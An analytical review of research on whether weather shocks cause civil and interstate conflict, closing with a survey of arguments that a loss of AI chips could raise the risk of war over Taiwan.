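Weather is close to random, so a researcher can estimate its total effect on conflict without knowing the channel. Measuring the part that runs through income is harder, because war also lowers income. Economists often use an instrumental variable, which is something that changes income but that war can't change. Miguel and colleagues used rainfall in this way in 2004. In its simplest form, the estimate is a ratio:

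$$\text{effect of lost income on conflict} = \frac{\text{effect of poor rain on conflict}}{\text{effect of poor rain on income}}$$

The method requires that rain affect conflict *only* through income. Economists call this assumption the exclusion restriction. Suppose that poor rain lowers income by π per cent, that each per cent of lost income raises the risk of conflict by β points, and that poor rain also raises the risk by γ points in some other way. The ratio then gives

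$$\frac{\beta\pi + \gamma}{\pi} = \beta + \frac{\gamma}{\pi}$$

In an invented example, a dry year lowers income by 2 per cent, and each per cent of lost income adds 0.2 points of risk. Dry roads also make it easier to move fighters, which adds another 0.6 points. The method divides the total effect, one point, by the loss of income and gives 0.5 points for each per cent, two and a half times the true figure. If the dry year lowered income by only 1 per cent, the estimate would be 0.8 points, four times the true figure. A small second route from rain to violence therefore distorts the estimate more when rain has less effect on income.

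Miguel and colleagues recognised the problem with roads and found that rainfall had no effect on the extent of usable roads. Jed Friedman, in the World Bank's *Economy, conflict, and rain revisited*, considered this test suggestive but not definitive. He had worked in Zambia, where a heavy rainy season could cut off whole districts for months.

Mellon (2025), in *Rain, rain, go away*, looked for such routes systematically by reviewing 289 studies, and identified 194 potential violations of the exclusion restriction in research that uses weather as an instrument. According to a summary by Poliscidata, a political-science teaching site, he found that plausible direct effects were often large enough to overturn published results. Bhavnani and Lacina's study gives one example. If drought leads to riots by making people move, a national study that attributes the whole effect of rain to income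 will be wrong, unless people moved only because their incomes fell.

The 194 variables may not all matter for conflict. Each violates the exclusion restriction only if it affects conflict other than through income. Mellon's criticism applies to claims about *why* weather affects conflict. Estimates of the total effect, like those in the 2013 and 2024 reviews, don't need the exclusion restriction.

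*Spurious Weather Effects* raises a problem that does threaten estimates of the total effect. Neighbouring places tend to have similar rain and may have other trends in common, so neighbouring districts in a conflict study don't count as independent tests. When standard tests were run on simulated data of this kind, they found an effect that wasn't there in 99 per cent of cases at worst. The paper also re-examined a study of rain and voter turnout in Norway. It substituted rain on days with no election, and the estimates were far from the pattern that chance should produce. The paper recommends controls for trends across space and time.

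### Riots below the dams

Sarsons (2015), in *Rainfall and conflict*, tested the exclusion restriction for religious riots in India, which is the assumption that poor rain leads to riots only by lowering income. Irrigation dams protect downstream farms from poor rain, so if the assumption holds, poor rain should have much less effect on riots there. Income in the downstream districts was much less sensitive to rainfall, but rain shocks predicted riots there just as strongly as elsewhere.

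That is strong evidence that rain can affect riots without going through local farm income. Friedman, writing about an early version of the paper, suggested that people may be less willing to gather for a riot in heavy rain. He also noted that violence might spread from unprotected districts to protected ones, which would make the dams appear to have no effect even if income was the cause. Sarsons had looked only at rain in the same year as the riots, while Miguel and colleagues also used rain from the year before.

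Gatti and colleagues suggest that Sarsons's finding is also limited because Hindu–Muslim riots happen mainly in cities, where people depend less directly on the harvest. In Indonesia, they also found no sign that farming explained violence over ethnic identity, although it did seem to explain violence over land. Sarsons's finding is therefore a good reason to doubt the income channel for religious riots, but a weaker reason to doubt it for rural rebellion.

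Another way to test the income channel is to look at a fall in income that weather didn't cause. Iyer and Topalova (2014) used changes in India's exposure to foreign trade. Trade shocks that raised relative poverty also raised violent and property crime, much as rainfall shocks did. Rain can't explain the effect of the trade shocks, but the study measured crime rather than conflict between groups.

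### A guaranteed job in India

If lost income leads to violence, replacing the income should weaken the effect of bad weather. India's rural employment guarantee, which the government introduced in stages, offers 100 days of work at the minimum wage. *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?* (Fetzer 2020) compares the relationship between monsoon rain and violence in the Maoist, or Naxalite, rebellion before and after the scheme reached a district. Fetzer's earlier summary, *Can workfare programmes moderate violence?*, reports that the overall relationship disappeared after the scheme arrived.

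The level of violence also fell. The Century Foundation's *Reducing Climate Shocks in India Through Social Insurance* reports Fetzer's early estimate of a 30 to 50 per cent reduction, which appeared two years after the scheme began. This is a separate finding because a scheme could reduce violence equally in wet and dry years without changing the effect of rain on violence.

Some of the fall in violence may have come from better policing and government rather than from higher wages. *Fighting Maoist violence with promises* found that the scheme increased violence in the short run because the police launched more attacks, and that they captured more Maoists. Civilians who valued the scheme may have begun to help the police. *(When) Do Anti-Poverty Programs Reduce Violence?* (2014) found a large long-run reduction, overwhelmingly in districts where the local state was already capable of running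 the programme. These results are consistent with the delay Fetzer found.

*Public works programs and agricultural risk* found that the scheme made crop yields more sensitive to poor rain, perhaps because workers left the fields for guaranteed jobs or because farmers took more risks. If the link between rain and rebellion still disappeared, the scheme must have worked by some means other than protecting harvests, probably by supporting incomes through guaranteed wages. Sarma (2019), in *Domestic Violence and Workfare*, found a smaller change in the home, with the scheme reducing the effect of poor rain on officially reported domestic violence by 22 per cent.

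### Cash in Mexico

Burke and colleagues describe a similar test by Garg and colleagues of Progresa, a Mexican cash-transfer programme. The test compared the effect of unusual heat on homicide before and after the programme expanded, in places that did and didn't benefit. The effect weakened where the money arrived, but returned to its original level over the following five years.

Cash doesn't change the temperature, so the initial change suggests that even the link between heat and homicide depends partly on money. Because the change later faded, an evaluation that ended after a year or two would have wrongly reported a lasting success. The results of the other studies may also be temporary.

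### Irrigation in Indonesia

Gatti and colleagues studied 201 Indonesian districts from 1998 to 2014. They used each district's irrigation capacity from before 1998, which later violence couldn't have influenced, and tested whether growing-season rain had less effect on violence where there was more irrigation. A fall in rain of one standard deviation was associated with about 0.30 extra violent incidents per district a year, compared with an average of 9.1. Each standard deviation of extra irrigation reduced that increase by 0.11 incidents, or 36 per cent.

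The 36 per cent is much less certain than it looks. The standard error on the 0.30 is 0.29, so the effect that irrigation is supposed to reduce could itself be zero. The results are clearer for particular types of violence:

| Type of incident | Extra incidents when rain falls by 1σ | Reduction per 1σ of irrigation | Reduction as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.30 (not significant) | 0.11 | 36% |
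| Land and other resources | 0.11 | 0.018 | 16% |
| Vigilante attacks | 0.32 | 0.068 | 21% |

Irrigation reduced the effect of rain on the rice harvest by only about 10 per cent. If rain caused violence only through the harvest, and in proportion to it, irrigation should also reduce the effect of rain on violence by about 10 per cent. Chance could explain the difference between that figure and the estimates for land disputes and vigilante attacks.

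Irrigated districts might also be more peaceful for other reasons, such as better government. To check this, Gatti and colleagues looked at hydropower dams, which governments may place for similar political reasons but which don't water crops. They found no protective effect, but the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as irrigation's, so the check is only mildly reassuring. They urge readers not to treat the irrigation result as certainly causal.

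Burke and colleagues cite a historical parallel in China, where the link between droughts and peasant revolts weakened as farmers adopted the drought-resistant sweet potato between 1470 and 1900.

### Herders in government

Eberle and colleagues found that heat had a much larger effect on conflict where farmers and herders live side by side. McGuirk and Nunn's work on African herders, which Burke and colleagues summarise, helps to explain why:

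> poor rain → herders move their animals onto farmland → clashes with farmers

The effect was weaker where herders were better represented in the national government. A group with allies in power may get grazing rights or compensation without fighting. But countries that include herders in government may also have fairer courts or a less violent past, and either could explain the weaker effect. The evidence for inclusion is therefore weaker than the evidence for India's scheme, where researchers could compare the same districts before and after it began.

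### What eleven experts concluded

Mach and colleagues tried to find out what the two sides of the climate–conflict dispute could agree on. They chose 12 experts with different disciplines and views about climate from about 65 candidates, and 11 took part. The panel included Burke, Buhaug and O'Loughlin, who had argued against one another in print. Each expert gave a six- to eight-hour interview, which included questions about how they might be wrong. The group then met for two days, and the experts could revise their answers afterwards.

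The 11 experts considered only organised armed conflict *within* countries. From a list of 16 causes, each expert ranked the six that had most influenced the risk over the past century. All 11 included low socioeconomic development, and the other leading causes were weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence. Only two included climate. The group also ranked climate as the cause with the most uncertain influence.

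The experts also had low confidence about how climate leads to conflict. They thought it had most often acted through economic shocks and dependence on natural resources, both of which they ranked well below the leading causes of conflict. They considered the leading causes relatively insensitive to climate.

The panel's best-known figures are averages of the 11 experts' answers to different questions:

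| Average | What it refers to | Range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | The share of past conflicts in which climate substantially increased the risk | 0–15% |
| 13% | The probability that warming of about 2 °C above pre-industrial levels would substantially increase the risk of conflict, compared with today's climate | 1–30% |
| 26% | The same probability for warming of about 4 °C | 10–50% |

The two probabilities assume that societies stay as they are now, with the same incomes and governments. "Substantially" means the effects would be severe and widespread. Risk here combines how likely conflict is with how much harm it does, so it could rise if wars became deadlier but no more frequent.

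The 26 per cent is a probability about one imagined future. It is therefore neither a forecast that conflict will rise by 26 per cent nor the share of future wars that climate will cause. The 5 per cent is a share of past conflicts, so dividing the 26 per cent by it doesn't show how much climate's influence would grow. Stanford University's press release, *Does climate change cause armed conflict?*, nevertheless said that at 4 °C this influence would "increase more than five times".

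The headline figures also leave out moderate increases. In their individual answers, the experts gave a moderate increase at 4 °C an average probability of 35 per cent, which brings the total for an increase of either size to 61 per cent. For past conflicts, they thought climate had made a negligible difference 77 per cent of the time.

The experts based these judgements on existing research rather than new evidence, and made them before the 2024 review lowered the estimated average effect on group conflict. The judgements are valuable mainly because people who had disagreed for a decade accepted both that climate had affected armed conflict and that other causes mattered much more. The panel also estimated a 67 per cent chance that substantial investment in preventing conflict could reduce the climate-related risk for conflicts like those of the past, and a 57 per cent chance that it could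 do so in a world 4 °C warmer.

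## Do climate shocks raise the risk of war between states?

Mach and colleagues' panel judged only conflict within countries. Nearly all the pooled evidence also covers only such conflict, so the figures for civil wars and riots don't establish how weather affects relations between states. A few researchers have studied those relations directly, but they mostly count threats and clashes rather than wars, and they disagree about whether bad weather makes states more or less likely to fight.

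### Interstate war in the pooled studies

Hsiang and colleagues listed 30 studies of intergroup conflict in the table that accompanies their 2013 review. None of the 22 studies that use data starting in 1950 or later has war between states as its outcome. Of those 22, 15 cover civil conflict or civil war, sometimes together with communal violence. Five cover riots, land invasions and other violence between groups, and two cover political instability. Only two of the 30 studies have an outcome labeled "transboundary" in the table, one on China from 220 to 1839 and the other on Europe from 1500 to 1900.

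Because the pooled averages use only data from after 1950, the well-known 14 per cent includes no interstate wars at all.

The newer meta-analysis probably has the same gap. Miguel's slides from March 2025, also titled *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, give "civil war, riots, communal conflict" as examples of what its 47 studies of intergroup conflict cover. These are only examples, so one of the 47 could still concern conflict between states. The slides give a median increase of about 5 per cent for each 1σ of heat.

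*The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, a review by Xie, Hao and colleagues, leaves out interstate conflict because earlier work suggests that climate is less likely to cause it. That may be right, but one of the three works cited for this is the study by Mach and colleagues, whose panel gave no estimate for conflict between states. If reviewers leave out interstate war because they expect to find little, the lack of findings is not evidence that climate has little effect on it.

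### Warming and peace since industrialisation

Gartzke (2012), in *Could climate change precipitate peace?*, compared global warming with international conflict since Europe industrialised. He looked at the world as a whole and found that states fought one another less as the planet warmed. He didn't conclude that warming makes peace, because economic growth could explain both trends:

> industrial growth → more carbon emissions → warming
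>
> industrial growth → richer states → less conflict between states

He then added measures of development, democracy, trade and international institutions to the analysis. The rise in average income explained the trend towards peace best.

Controlling for income is easier to defend here than in Buhaug's study of African civil wars, because economic growth preceded and contributed to both the warming and the peace. The control isn't perfect, since a hot year can also lower income, but over two centuries growth's effect on emissions matters more.

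Controls also can't fully separate the effect of warming from the effects of other long-term trends. A constant for each year would remove global warming from the model entirely, as it would El Niño. But El Niño comes and goes every few years, while warming has mostly gone in one direction. So have many other things, such as the number of international organisations, and any of them would fit the decline in conflict about as well as warming does. Sutton and colleagues had raised a similar objection about Africa.

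Gartzke's study is therefore better evidence about long trends than about shocks. It shows that states have become more peaceful even as the climate has warmed, but not how an unusually hot or dry year affects the risk of war. Gartzke also suggested that climate policy could cause wars if it stalled growth in middle-income states, which are the most conflict-prone. That is speculative, because middle-income states may fight more for reasons other than their income, such as where they are or how recently they became independent.

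### Rainfall in pairs of states

*Trends and Triggers Redux* (Devlin and Hendrix, 2014) studies militarized interstate disputes. Like most research on interstate conflict, it analyzes pairs of states, or dyads. It separates two ways rainfall might matter. A trend is a long-term feature of the climate, such as low average rainfall, and might affect how prone a pair is to disputes in general. A trigger is a year-to-year change and might affect when a dispute breaks out.

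On long-run trends, they found more disputes between states with low average rainfall and between states with highly variable rainfall. Climate Diplomacy's *Trends and Triggers*, a summary of their policy brief, reports that variability mattered more than low rainfall. On short-term triggers, they found fewer disputes when both states had less rain than normal in the same year.

The finding about triggers is more informative about shocks than the finding about trends. The long-term climate of a pair of states hardly changes, so the finding about trends rests largely on comparing different pairs, which has the same problem as comparing Norway with Nigeria. A year in which both states are dry is closer to a natural experiment.

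Years of shared drought were quieter, possibly because each government had less money and food for a military campaign. The scarcity argument implies that these years should be the most dangerous, because two countries that draw on one river both need more of its water in a drought, and whatever one takes leaves less for the other. Xie and colleagues report something similar inside countries, where a disaster that hurts the warring parties tends to calm the fighting in the short term, while one that weakens only the government can encourage rebels to attack more.

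States can also respond to a shortage by negotiating. Koubi points out that countries often cooperate over shared water and that many have signed agreements to divide it. Even so, she considers the Nile a long-standing source of tension. Egypt gets 90 per cent of its fresh water from the river and fears that Ethiopia's Grand Renaissance Dam will leave it short in a drought.

### Claims to land, rivers and sea

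*Climate Bones of Contention*, by Schmidt, Lee and Mitchell, gives more detailed numbers and looks at an earlier stage of conflict. Before two states fight over a border or a river, one of them usually makes a diplomatic claim to it. Fewer than half of these claims lead to a militarized dispute. The paper therefore examines both whether unusual weather makes a new claim more likely and whether it makes an existing claim more likely to turn into a militarized dispute.

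They used data on the Americas and Europe from 1901 to 2001. The first question involved 68,708 observations, each one pair of states in one year, and the second involved 6,679 observations of pairs that already had a claim. For each claim, they distinguished the challenger, which wants to change who controls something, from the target, which wants to keep things as they are. They measured each country's temperature and rainfall in standard deviations from its long-run average. They also included squared terms so that the analysis could detect a higher risk in both very wet and very dry years.

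They had two reasons to expect an effect. A state whose land or water is losing value may want someone else's, and a state that can't predict its future supply may try to secure it early. They illustrated both with Bolivia and Chile. Rainfall in Bolivia had been declining before the country challenged Chile's diversion of the Lauca River, and it had also become more variable before Bolivia's 1939 claim. Chile's rainfall was more variable than usual before its 1999 claim over the Silala River. These examples clarify the theory, but, like Homer-Dixon's cases, each starts from a conflict that happened.

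The results for new claims were weak. A challenger with rainfall two standard deviations from normal in either direction had slightly more than twice the usual odds of making a territorial claim. But heat was associated with fewer claims of all kinds, contrary to what the researchers expected. A challenger one standard deviation hotter than normal had about 29 per cent lower odds of making a new claim.

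Gartzke's problem may explain the result for heat. The conference version of the study lists no trend or year constants among its controls, and the end of the twentieth century was warmer than the beginning. If states made fewer new claims in later decades for other reasons, such as a stronger norm against taking territory, the decline could appear in the model as an effect of heat. Schmidt and colleagues listed long-term warming and territorial norms as subjects for future work.

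Rainfall had clear effects on existing territorial claims, in opposite directions for the two sides. The table shows the coefficients as changes in the odds of a militarized dispute in a given year, compared with a year of normal rain in both countries.

| Challenger's rainfall | Target's rainfall | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ wetter | Normal | +54% |
| 1σ drier | Normal | −25% |
| Normal | 1σ wetter | −24% |
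| Normal | 1σ drier | +27% |
| 1σ wetter | 1σ drier | +96% |
| 1σ drier | 1σ drier | −5% |

Disputes were less likely when the challenger was dry, although the scarcity argument predicts that a dry challenger will be more aggressive. They were most likely when the challenger was wet and the target was dry, which looks more like a strong state taking advantage of a weak one than a desperate state seizing what it needs. However, the outcome variable measures only whether a dispute occurred, so a dry target may sometimes have acted first, which is how Schmidt and colleagues interpret the result.

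In the last row, where both countries are dry, the two effects nearly cancel. Neighbours often have the same weather, so a study that used one average rainfall figure for each pair could find almost no effect even if the table is right. The row fits Devlin and Hendrix's finding reasonably well, although they found that disputes fell rather than barely changed.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. First, some of the significant results could be due to chance. Excluding the models that combine all claims, the study tests 48 climate coefficients. Five are significant at the 0.05 level, and chance alone would produce two or three. The strongest result is the effect of the challenger's rainfall on territorial disputes. If climate had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the 48 results would be that strong about 5 per cent of the time. Second, each country's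 rainfall appears in every pair that includes that country, which can make the standard errors too small unless the model allows for it.

The study gives almost no information about rivers, where people most often expect "water wars". The margin of error for the effect of the challenger's rainfall runs from a 72 per cent fall in the odds of a dispute to a 47-fold rise.

Schmidt and colleagues called their findings mixed in these slides, but they were more confident in the published version of 2021. They report there that larger deviations and more volatile conditions raise the risk of both new claims and militarization, and that climate change acts as a trigger for states that want to change the status quo. The emphasis on these challengers is consistent with the earlier results, but some of the earlier estimates pointed in the opposite direction.

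*Disasters and the Dynamics of Interstate Rivalry* (Lee, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), by the same researchers and a fourth colleague, examines how disasters affect rivalries, which are long-running hostile relationships between two states. Hostility between rivals tends to stay steady until a major shock disturbs it, and some scholars hope that a disaster might be the shock that brings peace. Lee and colleagues argue that disasters are more likely to increase conflict, partly because a leader in trouble at home may start a quarrel abroad. This differs from the shared-drought finding, but a flood or earthquake often hits only one of two rivals, and Schmidt and colleagues found that uneven shocks raised the risk.

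### Wars before the twentieth century

The historical evidence linking climate to war across borders is stronger. Bai and Kung found that clashes between China and nomadic peoples on its frontier were more common in dry decades. Tol and Wagner found that colder periods in Europe were more violent. Zhang and colleagues found that wars across the northern hemisphere between 1400 and 1900 became more frequent as temperatures fell, which they attributed to failed harvests.

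These results are hard to apply to the present. In most of these societies nearly everyone farmed and rulers lived off the harvest, whereas a modern government can import grain and borrow money. The nomads who attacked China, unlike a modern state, had no fixed borders, and their herds depended directly on rain. Tol and Wagner also divide 400 years into decades, which gives only about 40 observations, and they use reconstructed temperatures rather than thermometer readings.

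The direction of the effect is also a problem. If cold caused wars in Europe by ruining crops, warming might have reduced them there. Tol and Wagner also found that the link weakened as Europe industrialised, and Gartzke argues that industrialisation later made states more peaceful.

### How many wars would a study need?

Wars between states are so rare that a study could easily miss a real effect. A simple calculation shows how easily.

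Suppose that a researcher gives every year a score, *z*, for how many standard deviations it was above or below normal temperature. The researcher then looks up the score for the year in which each war began and averages the scores. If heat has no effect, wars begin in ordinary years and the average should be close to zero. If each 1σ of heat multiplies the risk of war by $e^{\beta}$, and the scores follow a bell curve, the average should be close to β:

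$$\hat{\beta} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_j, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

*N* is the number of wars, and β is the effect in logs, so a 14 per cent increase means β = ln(1.14), or about 0.13. The standard error is simple because the scores have a standard deviation of one.

Version 4.0 of the Correlates of War list includes 38 interstate wars that began between 1946 and 2007. The standard error is therefore 1/√38, or 0.16, which is larger than the 0.13 the researcher is trying to detect. Adding the few later wars, such as Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, would hardly change this.

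With 38 wars, an apparent increase has to be at least 37 per cent per 1σ to be statistically significant. The chance of reaching significance when an effect is real is the study's statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. For that, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero:

$$N = \left(\frac{2.8}{\beta}\right)^2$$

| True effect per 1σ | Where the figure comes from | Power with 38 wars | Wars needed for 80% power | Years needed at the 1946–2007 rate |
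|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2013 median for intergroup conflict | 13% | 460 | 750 |
| 5% | Median in Miguel's 2025 slides | 6% | 3,300 | 5,400 |
| 2.5% | The IGC's figure for the 2024 average | 5% | 12,900 | 21,000 |

A test at the usual 0.05 level gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no effect. A study of 38 wars would detect either of the two smaller effects hardly more often than that.

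A statistically significant result from so few wars would also be misleading. If the true effect is 14 per cent, any significant increase will be at least two and a half times too large. If the true effect is 2.5 per cent, about one in three significant results will have the wrong sign, making heat appear to prevent wars.

Extending the data back to 1816 helps only a little. The same list has 95 wars since then, which raises the power to detect a 14 per cent effect to about 25 per cent, but the longer period adds a century in which armies, governments and economies were very different.

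Including more countries doesn't help much either, because precision depends on the number of wars, not the number of peaceful years around them. For example, Schmidt and colleagues' estimate for the effect of a challenger's rainfall on all existing claims has a standard error of 0.081. The formula gives that figure for about 150 independent events, although the model has 6,679 observations.

The table probably understates the problem. Wars aren't fully independent, since one can lead to another or two can share a cause. The Suez war and the Soviet invasion of Hungary both began in the autumn of 1956, so the formula counts that year's weather twice. Controls for trends also remove some of the temperature variation needed to estimate an effect.

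Thirty-eight wars are enough to reveal a very large effect. If a one-standard-deviation rise in temperature doubled the risk of war, a study would detect it about 99 per cent of the time. The record since 1945 provides little evidence about whether there is a smaller effect.

### Counting disputes instead of wars

Researchers can get many more events by counting militarized disputes, as Devlin and Hendrix did. Correlates of War records more than 2,000 of them since 1816. With 2,000 independent events, the standard error falls to 0.022, and a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 6.5 per cent. It would almost certainly detect a 14 per cent effect but would have only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting one of 2.5 per cent.

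The cost is that most disputes never become wars, so a study of disputes can answer a question about wars only by assuming something about escalation:

$$\text{wars} = \text{disputes} \times \text{share of disputes that become wars}$$

Suppose a decade normally has 100 disputes, four of which become wars, and a run of bad weather raises the number of disputes by 14 per cent.

| What the weather does | Disputes | Share that become wars | Wars |
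|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal decade) | 100 | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Adds disputes of every kind | 114 | 4.0% | 4.6 |
| Adds only minor disputes, such as fishing quarrels | 114 | 3.5% | 4.0 |
| Adds disputes and makes governments readier to fight | 114 | 5.0% | 5.7 |

A study of disputes would report the same 14 per cent in the last three rows, although the number of wars does not change in one of them and rises by more than 40 per cent in another. The third row is plausible for climate because, if warmer seas move fish stocks across a boundary, patrol boats may confront trawlers more often without either government considering war.

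Disputes are also harder to measure than wars. A war with 1,000 battle deaths is hard to overlook, but a naval threat may be recorded only if a newspaper reported it, so the data are probably better for some countries and decades than for others. Many disputes also involve the same few pairs of rivals, so 2,000 disputes provide less evidence than 2,000 independent events would.

Even studies of disputes often cannot rule out a moderate effect. In Schmidt and colleagues' model of all existing claims, the estimate for the challenger's temperature is not statistically significant. But its margin of error ranges from a 10 per cent fall in the odds of a dispute to a 35 per cent rise, so it is weak evidence either way.

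### No effect, a small effect, or effects that cancel

Weather may have no effect on wars between states. The main explanations for its effect on civil conflict apply less well to them. A rebel leader can recruit more cheaply when crops fail, but a government already has an army. A bad harvest may cut a government's revenue, which weakens it against its own rebels but also leaves it less to spend on a foreign war. Homer-Dixon's team also found little support for the idea that states go to war over renewable resources. These are good reasons not to assume that the 14 per cent, or even the 2.5 per cent, applies to interstate war, but they don't show that the effect is zero.

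The effect could also be real but too small to detect. From 1946 to 2007, a new interstate war began about every 20 months. If each year had been one standard deviation hotter, a 14 per cent effect would have meant about one extra war every 12 years, and a 2.5 per cent effect about one every 65 years. Since a single war can kill hundreds of thousands of people, even the smaller effect could matter, but no analysis of the existing record could distinguish it from zero.

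Or weather could have large effects that cancel out on average. A drought may give a government a reason to take a neighbour's water but also leave it less able to do so. A drought in the neighbouring country may create an opportunity. Abundance can cause trouble too. Koubi notes that melting Arctic ice is exposing new resources, which Russia and Norway have strong reasons to secure. Schmidt and colleagues' results for territory are the best evidence for cancelling effects, and the shared-drought finding offers some support. If Schmidt and colleagues are right, the average effect of a drought is a poor guide to any particular pair of states, and which of the two is worse hit matters more.

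This last possibility is the easiest to test. Researchers could compare years in which the challenger fared better than the target with years in which it fared worse. The difference between two equal groups of events has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so detecting a 14 per cent difference would take about 1,800 independent events instead of 460. There have been too few wars for this, but there may be nearly enough recorded disputes. Schmidt and colleagues' sample ended in 2001 and covered only the Americas and Europe, so disputes from later years and from Asia, Africa and the Middle East could provide a fresh test. Researchers would need to state the expected pattern in advance, because with two countries, two kinds of weather and several kinds of claim, some combination will nearly always look significant.

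## Who says a compute shock would cause war, and what have past chip shocks done?

Most writers who connect AI chips with war are writing about Taiwan. China claims the island, and nearly all the leading AI chips come from one company there, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Their arguments differ in how much they claim:

- A compute shock raises the risk of war somewhat.
- A compute shock makes war likely.
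- A compute shock is enough to cause war.

Several writers hold the first version of the claim, and one comes close to the second but adds his own condition. None of the writers discussed here holds the third.

### Sabotage in an AI race

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI:

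> one state bids for AI dominance → rivals fear for their survival → spying, sabotage and cyberattacks → possibly strikes on data centres → at the extreme, wider hostilities

They think strikes on data centres are probably unnecessary, because quieter sabotage would work. They also hope the threat of sabotage will discourage the bid, much as the threat of retaliation discourages nuclear attack. But they expect that a crash US programme to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would typically lead to "extreme escalation".

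In this chain, a bid for dominance leads to the attack, and the attack causes the loss of computing power. They describe the same order for Taiwan, warning that a Chinese invasion would cut the West off from new AI chips and could give China the lead. They report that many analysts see at least a 10 per cent chance of an invasion within a decade, but they don't attribute that risk to a shortage of chips.

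Someone could still infer from their premises that a compute shock would cause war. They write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", and a state that suddenly lost its chips would have one. But that is an inference from the paper, and the response they predict is sabotage, which may stop well short of war.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. Its passages on Taiwan do begin with a lack of chips:

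> US export controls → China is short of computing power → China falls behind in AI → hawks urge a blockade or invasion of Taiwan

In the scenario, as Manuel reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and some Communist Party members discuss a blockade or full invasion of Taiwan. By August 2027 the United States has tightened its export controls. China's share is 10 per cent and American companies have 70 per cent, but TSMC still makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. Chinese hawks again urge action against Taiwan.

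But the Chinese leadership has other options. Doves suggest stealing another American AI model, and Chinese diplomats look for an arms control treaty. Both countries move forces around Taiwan in February 2027, but only after China steals a model and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks. Neither ending in the project's summary includes an invasion of Taiwan.

The summary says the race will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". If war came, the cause would be fear of the leading country's advantage. China's shortage in the story is also a gap that widens over years rather than a sudden loss. The scenario therefore supports at most the first version of the claim, and as fiction it shows only what its authors find plausible.

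### Two reasons why a cut-off might be dangerous

Ben Thompson makes a more direct argument in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, a February 2025 article in his technology newsletter, Stratechery. He describes two ways that denying chips to China could endanger Taiwan.

> US chip bans → China makes its own chips → China depends less on TSMC → attacking Taiwan costs China less

One argument is that US chip bans would leave only the United States with AI that matters in war. Waiting would then become risky for China, so it would act "sooner rather than later."

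The second chain resembles the scarcity argument because the danger comes from what China lacks. The first is almost the opposite, because the danger grows as China learns to manage without Taiwanese chips. A study that looked for conflict just after a cut-off could therefore miss the first chain's effect, which might take a decade to appear.

Thompson thinks that whether a restriction raises the risk depends on which input it cuts off. He would let Chinese companies buy the best Nvidia chips and have their own designs made at TSMC, but he would tighten the ban on selling China chipmaking machines. He thinks both steps would keep China dependent on Taiwan.

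He went further in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, from January 2026. If the United States alone had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, he wrote, China's best strategy would change to "taking TSMC off of the board", and missiles could do this without an invasion. That is close to saying an attack would be likely. But his argument depends on a decisive American lead in military AI, which a loss of chips might not produce. It also depends on Chinese leaders recognising such a lead and accepting the risk of war with the United States.

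Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, combine the two chains. The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island because everyone depends on it. They argue that US controls have weakened China's reason to spare the factories, while fear of an insurmountable American lead could give it a reason to disrupt them. They think this incentive is strongest now and will weaken as TSMC builds more capacity in the United States. They don't expect that capacity to be meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030.

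They qualify their claim, writing that political considerations "will remain the primary factor" in China's decisions about Taiwan and that Chinese leaders may not believe a decisive form of AI is close. A weak economy and doubts about the army's readiness also give Xi Jinping, China's president, reasons to wait.

### Can an attacker capture a supply chain?

The Japanese navy could seize oil fields in the 1940s and then pump the oil, but *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that an invader who seized chip factories would lose the suppliers they depend on. TSMC's most advanced lines need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and those machines need German optics. The factories also need American design software and Japanese chemicals. ASML and TSMC have reportedly also prepared a way to disable the machines remotely.

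For Pham and Scholten, this wider network deters war, and TSMC alone would not. If TSMC could make chips from Taiwanese inputs only, they argue, China would have a reason to invade. They worry that US controls are weakening the deterrent by pushing China to replace each foreign supplier:

> broad export controls → China develops substitutes → a war would cut China off from less → weaker deterrence

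Pham and Scholten share Thompson's worry about self-sufficiency but disagree with his remedy. Thompson wants a stricter ban on chipmaking machines so that China needs Taiwan. Pham and Scholten think broad controls on such technology speed up China's efforts to replace it, so they favour narrower controls with conditions for lifting them. They accept that controls can delay China, and they cite assessments that it won't have its own working version of ASML's most advanced machines before 2030. The disagreement is partly about timing, because they assume the risk of war is spread over the short and long term. They concede that someone who expects a conflict soon might reasonably prefer the delay.

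Their argument supports the first version of the claim. They say that breaking the supply chains would not make war certain and that preserving them would not rule it out.

### Would destroying the factories help China?

If China can't run captured factories, it would have to gain from their destruction instead. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an invasion to harm Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because China is building up its own chip industry. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* counters that the United States might keep its advantage, since it would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and would still have TSMC's factory in Arizona. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that chips made in Arizona still have to go back to Taiwan for packaging before customers can use them, which weakens that argument.

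Claus Aasholm, a semiconductor analyst, has described a scenario in which China benefits by wiping out Taiwan's chip industry, though he says he has no indication that this is about to happen. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC* gives the numbers behind his argument. Taiwan has 22 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity, South Korea has 28 per cent and China has 12 per cent. The article says China's share would jump to about a third if a war removed Taiwan's and South Korea's capacity, but on those figures it would be 12 out of the remaining 50, or 24 per cent. China's share would grow without China gaining any chips, and most of its capacity can't make leading AI chips.

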